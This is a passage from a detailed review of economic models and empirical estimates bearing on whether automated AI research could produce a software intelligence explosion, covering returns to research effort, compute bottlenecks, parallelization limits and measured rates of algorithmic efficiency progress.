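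They also recognize that the main simulation probably overestimates the explosion if earlier AI systems have already found the easiest improvements. In another version, where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. The chance is higher because this version starts earlier, so it uses a higher r (a median of 1.7) and leaves three more factors of ten to gain. This is consistent with the warning, because the gains include improvements that developers make on the way to full automation. A newcomer that arrived at the end of that period would find those improvements already in use.

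### Whether more researchers can make up for fixed compute

Forethought gives labor and compute fixed weights, which is a strong assumption because it means that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips, though at a worsening rate. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as one of three cases. They distinguish the cases by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory uses σ% more compute per researcher.

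The table gives the condition for an explosion in each case, where γ is the weight of compute in research. The last column uses the median values from the Davidson and Houlden simulation (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5).

| Relation between labor and compute | Condition | Explosion at those values? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | λ > β | Yes: 0.6 is above 0.25 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ) · λ > β | Yes, narrowly: 0.3 is above 0.25 |
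| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β < 0 | No |

If substitution is easy, AI researchers can make up for the missing chips by designing better experiments and running fewer or smaller ones. If it is hard, the number of chips caps total research effort. An explosion then requires β to be negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

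Even when fixed compute limits research effort, the limit can be high. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labor and compute, weighted equally, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labor can only double the laboratory's research effort. If σ is 0.8, it can raise that effort 16-fold. Both values rule out a lasting explosion, but the second allows a large temporary speed-up.

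To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, a value that makes an explosion possible. Their second was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

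The two estimates conflict because they measure the compute used in research differently. The first counts raw compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. The second counts the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that researchers could not easily replace those experiments.

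Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of the best models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The second depends on the weak assumption that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could make the estimate badly wrong.

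The amount is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training. Even so, the sign of the second estimate shouldn't carry much weight until companies publish how they divide their compute.

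Fixed compute can also limit how much a better algorithm helps. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by training compute, and further improvements add nothing until the developer buys more chips. But they suggest that this limit may not be inherent. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and they would look for different ones if compute were fixed.

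### Limits to working in parallel

Another weakness of the production function at high levels of automation is that it sets no maximum on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes about two hours.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects that extrapolation in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. In AI research, some steps of an experiment likewise have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results.

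Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Research effort depends on the number of researchers or on this technology, whichever is scarcer. If the technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI software in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

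This makes a high estimate of r weaker evidence for an explosion. In Trammell's model, self-improvement with fixed chips won't explode if AI software has historically improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If software has improved faster, an explosion is possible but no longer guaranteed. Historical data can't show whether one would happen, because the research workforce has never grown quickly enough to make coordination the main bottleneck.

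AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time jump in how many of them can usefully work together. But copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of people who think differently. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence doesn't establish this. Experiments with growing numbers of parallel agents could measure how much adding agents helps.

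### A first estimate for current AI

Most of these models start when AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already self-sustaining in mid-2026, while people still did much of the work. They multiplied r by the rise in research effort from a more capable model and by the rise in capability from better algorithms. The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1. If AI does all the research and the researchers' ability is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the feedback sustains itself if r alone is above 1.

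They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They set r at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer. The threshold is therefore a gain of about 15% in research productivity per point.

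They put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is two doublings over 16 points on the index, or one for every 8, which is too slow to meet a threshold of one for every 4.5. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56.

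The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, it comes from a survey about a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), and engineering is only part of research. A lower figure would make the feedback even weaker. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

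The choice of r matters even more. The same paper lists published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though they cover different parts of AI development. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

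The estimate is therefore only weak evidence that the threshold is still some way off. In a note for METR, two of the economists who produced it called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The speed of progress alone won't show whether AI research has reached the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold and finds that AI research can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid even if research hasn't crossed it.

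The calculation also holds compute fixed, while in practice better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the contribution of this spending adds to that of the research feedback, so with 0.56 from research, spending would need to contribute another 0.44 to make the whole process self-sustaining. They haven't estimated how much it contributes, and they expect the larger economic effects to work more slowly. A newcomer without paying customers or willing investors would have to rely on better software alone.

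## How fast algorithms have improved, and whether the pace has fallen

Many of the numbers in the growth models above come from past algorithmic progress. Older areas of computer science have decades of records of this progress, because their problems are exactly defined and researchers can count the steps a program takes. The records for language models are shorter and much messier.

### Puzzles, games and textbook algorithms

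In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected evidence on logic puzzles, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, hoping to learn how quickly AI systems might one day improve. In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that probably came from faster computers. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware. Grace warned that people had drawn attention to mixed integer programming because it had improved so fast.

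Whether progress seems to be slowing depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning. Grace suggested that, for predicting self-improvement, output should probably be measured on the same scale as input. Training efficiency comes close to this because it expresses an improvement in method as an amount of compute.

Grace's most detailed data came from contests in Boolean satisfiability, where a program must decide whether any combination of true and false values meets a long list of conditions. The organizers reused some puzzles in later contests. On puzzles that had taken less than a second, the best time fell by about 9% a year, compared with 24% a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If times fall fastest on slow puzzles, progress on any single puzzle should slow as programs get quicker at it. But overall progress sped up, from 13% a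 year in 2007–2009 to 36% in 2009–2011. Three contests are too few to establish a trend, and only 20 of the comparisons involved the quickest puzzles.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got larger. By that standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

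Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items and by 28% a year on problems with a billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% at the smaller size and 43% at the larger.

Progress in this field slowed after the 1970s, when researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of the families they already knew. Both rates were lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been as good as they could be, that the remaining improvements may have been harder to find or smaller, or that researchers may have moved on to approximate methods. The last explanation would mean that the field slowed partly because researchers were putting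 less effort into it.

### When a proof ends progress

Algorithmic progress can stop for good, as it did on the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to the cube of the list's length. By 1982 researchers had a method that took a number proportional to the length itself. For a list of a million numbers, three successive improvements cut the number of steps by factors of about a million, 50,000 and 20, ignoring constant factors.

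Nobody has found a method with a better growth rate since, and nobody can, because any correct method must read every number. A number it skipped might be large enough to change the answer. A proof that every possible method needs at least some number of steps is called a lower bound. Here, the lower bound means that only constant factors can be improved.

Sorting has a lower bound too. A thousand items can be in 1,000! different orders, and a comparison between two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Bubble sort, a simple method, can take almost 500,000. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so a perfect method could save only another 5%.

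In cases like these, progress slows because hardly any improvements remain, so the slowdown doesn't show that the remaining ones have become harder to find. No known proof sets a comparable minimum on the compute needed to train a capable language model. Sherry and Thompson also studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks. Their results show that a field can run out of improvements, but they are weak evidence of how close AI research is to doing so.

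### How researchers estimate training efficiency

The simplest way to measure efficiency in AI is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. In an early example cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 15 or 16 months.

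The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Researchers multiply each system's training compute by an efficiency factor that grows over time, and look for the growth rate that best explains the systems' scores. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used this approach for image recognition and estimated that efficiency doubled about every nine months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for hundreds of language models. They estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled each year, and rose about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade up to 2023.

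Both approaches rely on little data. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon reach the top score on any given test, so few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. A trend line fitted to only a handful of models can give absurd results. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

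Ho's 2024 statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. If the developers with the best methods also bought the most chips, the model could attribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues had estimated. The model also assumed a constant rate of growth, so it could not have detected a slowdown.

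Later estimates are higher but hardly more precise. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) put results from many tests on a single scale, so that researchers could compare models with no tests in common. Its main method gave a sixfold gain per year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. A second method gave 20-fold, and a third gave tenfold, with individual estimates ranging from 2 to 400. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the main run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

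*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that their agreement is an illusion. Two measure the compute needed to train a model, while the third measures the cost of running one.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

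Each component gave less than a twofold gain. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving a step called normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training, gave 67%. A newer way of representing the order of words gave 44%, and a newer activation function, which sets how each artificial neuron responds to its input, gave 17%. Changing how the size of the training steps varies over time made less than a 5% difference.

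The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes made since 2017 would together have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects multiplied, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Moving from an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates the new engine's contribution. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to only about 76-fold.

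They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that much of the missing gain could come from scale. For each design, they fitted a curve of this form:

loss above the floor = A · C^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. A design with a larger α benefits more from extra compute. The modern transformer had an α of 0.093, and the LSTM had an α of 0.067.

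Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's loss above the floor by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% reduction, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large. Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

A second gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at moderate scale, but the newer rule's advantage grows at larger scales.

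Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Moving from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold, and everything else for about 2.6-fold. Measured in doublings, the first two make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large, and the difference might come from data or from many smaller inventions.

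The total is very uncertain because the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in a 2023 training run. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured results held fixed at one point. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

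Their list may even understate the importance of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute. It reached sevenfold in one study and 20-fold in the other, both at compute budgets no larger than those of 2023.

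### Progress without new inventions

If an algorithm's advantage over a baseline grows with scale, its measured efficiency can rise even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design with a larger budget each year, its efficiency compared with an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. If the mixture-of-experts gain over an ordinary transformer is taken as fixed, the same design is always twice as efficient as that transformer.

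Both calculations are correct. The first shows how badly an LSTM would do with today's compute, which matters little now that nobody at the frontier would train one. A self-improving system has to beat current methods, so current methods are the better baseline for judging its progress.

Forethought has estimated how much slower algorithmic progress would have been with compute fixed. Using larger totals from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it calculated a doubling time of about 7 months with the actual growth in compute, and about 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations, a small budget by current standards. Almost all of the progress in the fixed-compute case came from the switch to transformers, without which the doubling time would have been far longer.

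This makes a software intelligence explosion look less likely, since it would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Ho draws that conclusion, though he doesn't think a shortage of training compute rules one out. Forethought points out that the same evidence could support the opposite view. If larger budgets make new kinds of methods useful, a developer that stopped buying chips after building a very large stock might still have many methods left to discover at that scale.

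### What a small newcomer would miss

Suppose a newcomer has a thousandth of a leading laboratory's training compute. On the fitted curves, switching from an LSTM to a transformer helps the newcomer about 15 times less than it helps the laboratory. Both would already use transformers, so this difference no longer matters much. But the next invention of this kind might look useless in every experiment the newcomer has enough compute to run.

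Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives multi-query attention as an example of an advance that depends on compute. This technique, which reduces a model's memory use, was introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. Those models seldom ran short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew. In his team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three advances that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. He estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale.

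Small experiments can also make bad methods look good. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A newcomer limited to small experiments would then miss good methods and waste effort on bad ones.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers carry out the largest training runs. Josephson accepts the point but replies that "small" now means something different at a leading laboratory. An experiment on a few hundred of the best chips is small compared with the laboratory's main training run, but far more than an independent researcher can afford.

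A developer can still do well with less compute than its rivals. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while the final training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek had a very large budget, and Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at scale.

These findings complicate the idea that existing researchers take the easy gains first, because an improvement that nobody can detect with one compute budget may be obvious with a budget a thousand times larger. Forethought remarks that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Growth in compute may therefore keep creating small overhangs of easy gains, but whoever has the chips gets them first. A newcomer with better ideas but little compute would struggle to find these gains, while one with better ideas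 and plenty of compute might find some that the field could not have detected a few years earlier.

### How much comes from better data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency, and their designs don't look different enough to account for that. He attributes more of the gains to better training data, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues is much of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and have other models write additional material.

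Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the teacher's training compute, which makes the saving look larger than it is. Distillation also helps the leading developer less than it helps followers, because somebody has to train the better model first.

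The most direct comparison so far of gains from data and from model recipes is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared how much compute the models needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

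Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would again have overstated the combined effect, giving 44-fold. At 1.57-fold a year, the doubling time is about 18 months, much longer than the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Patel and Han think data quality might matter less for large models. Poor text uses up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model may do better with more text even if much of it is bad. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The experiment probably also understates the benefit of better recipes, since many were designed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which isn't a problem at the experiment's scale.

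If data is the main source of gains, a newcomer faces different limits. An automated researcher could test filtering methods by training many small models, which might speed up this work a lot. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed archive. Further gains would have to come from new sources or from text that models write, and Patel and Han didn't test how well model-written text works. A newcomer can also download the public collections, but its rivals have the same access.

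### Has the pace fallen?

The table shows the main estimates. Several have error ranges wider than the differences between them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15–16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
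| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, rebuilt from individual inventions | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models, main method | 6-fold | 5 months |

The highest estimate comes from recent models, but that isn't good evidence of acceleration because the estimates use different tests, amounts of compute and definitions of progress. Each is also an average over a whole period, so none can show whether the rate changed within it.

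The clearest sign of a slowdown in AI is in the design of small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the switch to transformers gave about a sixfold gain even at the smallest scale, while the four later changes they tested added only a third combined. But they tested only some of the changes made since 2017, and they didn't test changes to data. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from recipes since 2019, which suggests that work on model design continued to produce gains.

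Most of these measurements also leave out newer training methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run would have, though they cost more to use. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone. There is decent evidence that particular kinds of improvement have slowed, but no good evidence that overall progress has slowed.

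Returns to AI research could be falling even if the pace of progress is steady, because research effort has been growing. Suppose efficiency and the number of researchers both double every year. If 100 researchers produce the first doubling in efficiency, 1,600 produce the fifth, so each achieves a sixteenth as much.

Growth in compute has also hidden falling returns. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, which made old inventions more valuable without further research. If hiring or spending on chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress could slow even though new ideas were no harder to find than before.

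## Estimates of what extra research effort buys

Economists account for growth in research effort by comparing it with growth in efficiency. This gives an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to speed up.

### From two growth rates to one number

In the growth equation, r is λ/β, where λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing at r times that rate, so:

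r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The same record of progress can give different values of r, depending on how research effort is measured. Suppose that every year efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles, and the field's compute quadruples. Counting only researchers as effort gives an r of ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6, which implies that fully automated research would accelerate. Counting only compute gives ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.8, which implies a slowdown. Weighting researchers and compute equally gives about 1.06.

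Because r refers to cumulative effort, it also gives a rough idea of how much work a newcomer faces. To double efficiency once, a newcomer that starts from the field's published methods and duplicates nobody's work must put in as much effort as the field has ever spent if r is 1, 44% as much if r is 1.9, and 138% as much if r is 0.8. It might manage that quickly with a huge automated workforce, but not with a small one.

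### Chips and the wider economy

The best-known study of this kind outside AI is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its effective number of researchers, which they measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the mid-2010s, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

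Bloom and his colleagues also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r for chips was around 5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cite figures from Davidson's earlier work of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, but warn that these may be somewhat too high.

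For the whole economy, r is much lower, at about 0.4. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it rises by about 29% in the 13 years it takes research effort to double, which is a little over a third of a doubling. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that finding whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

### Estimates for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For image recognition, they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Ho and the economist Parker Whitfill later made new estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field,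 using a public database.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
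| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1. Chan and colleagues give the central estimates for the three AI fields as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

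The language model estimate looks like strong evidence for acceleration, since its whole range is above 1. But Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of effort, which combines staff and research compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. With growth rates in logarithms, the result is:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

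Efficiency tripled each year while compute spending grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Measuring research effort by what one leading company used, rather than by the number of papers, therefore halves r for language models.

Both figures come from a period when compute was growing. In a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so only the research labor grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labor has one-third of the weight, every estimate of r must be divided by three. This lowers the language model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32. All their central estimates are then below 1, though the top of the language model range is still slightly above 1.

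Forethought is more optimistic about returns, mostly because Eth and Davidson count more kinds of progress. They start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, giving the most weight to image recognition. They raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from training, such as fine-tuning and faster thinking, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't include. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware, with the lower values applying if progress depends on large experiments.

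These adjustments are judgments, and together they matter more than the original data. One of the supporting estimates also depends on an arbitrary choice of problem size. Eth and Davidson divide the 28% yearly improvement of the median family of algorithms by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. The 28% is Sherry and Thompson's figure for problems with a billion items. Their figure for problems with a thousand items is 6%, which would give an r of about 0.9. Eth and Davidson chose the larger size because AI works with large datasets, and they advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

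### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

All these estimates treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI considers this implausible. He points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

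Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

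If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited compute would raise output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the supply of AI labor doesn't grow.

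Each condition has its own version of r. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, as in the basic method. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Returns only 6% below this central estimate would rule out an explosion in his model.

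Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this with an estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks:

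capability returns = (k · s · h) ÷ ((1 − σ) · g)

In this formula, h is the growth rate of the time horizon, s is the share of that growth that comes from software, and g is the growth rate of research staff. The parameter k sets how quickly work becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. At his value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task substitutes for another. If substitution is hard, the remaining human tasks hold progress back more, and automation has to be faster.

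The result is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), which is well above 1 but depends on weak data. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 METR tasks that people had completed, only 15 of which took longer than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives a k of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks can't substitute for one another at all also lowers the returns to about 1.4, and both changes together lower them to about 0.5.

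Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, only efficiency was too slow, in 7% only capability was, and in 7% both were. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to give one. The median capability returns were 2.01, well below the 3.45 in his central calculation, because the ranges for k and σ include many values less favorable than the ones he used there.

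### Why the rate of efficiency progress matters most

In these simulations, learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

There are two reasons for this. The central estimate of efficiency returns is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small change in either direction reverses the outcome, whereas capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that a small error would not change it. Studies also disagree about efficiency progress by a factor of ten or more.

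Tadepalli averaged four growth rates. He gave half the weight to a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is closest to what his model needs, since the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. The other half is split equally between three estimates based on training:

- language models, whose efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year
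- image recognition, where it grew 2.5-fold a year
- the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that don't depend on scale, which amount to only about 9% a year.

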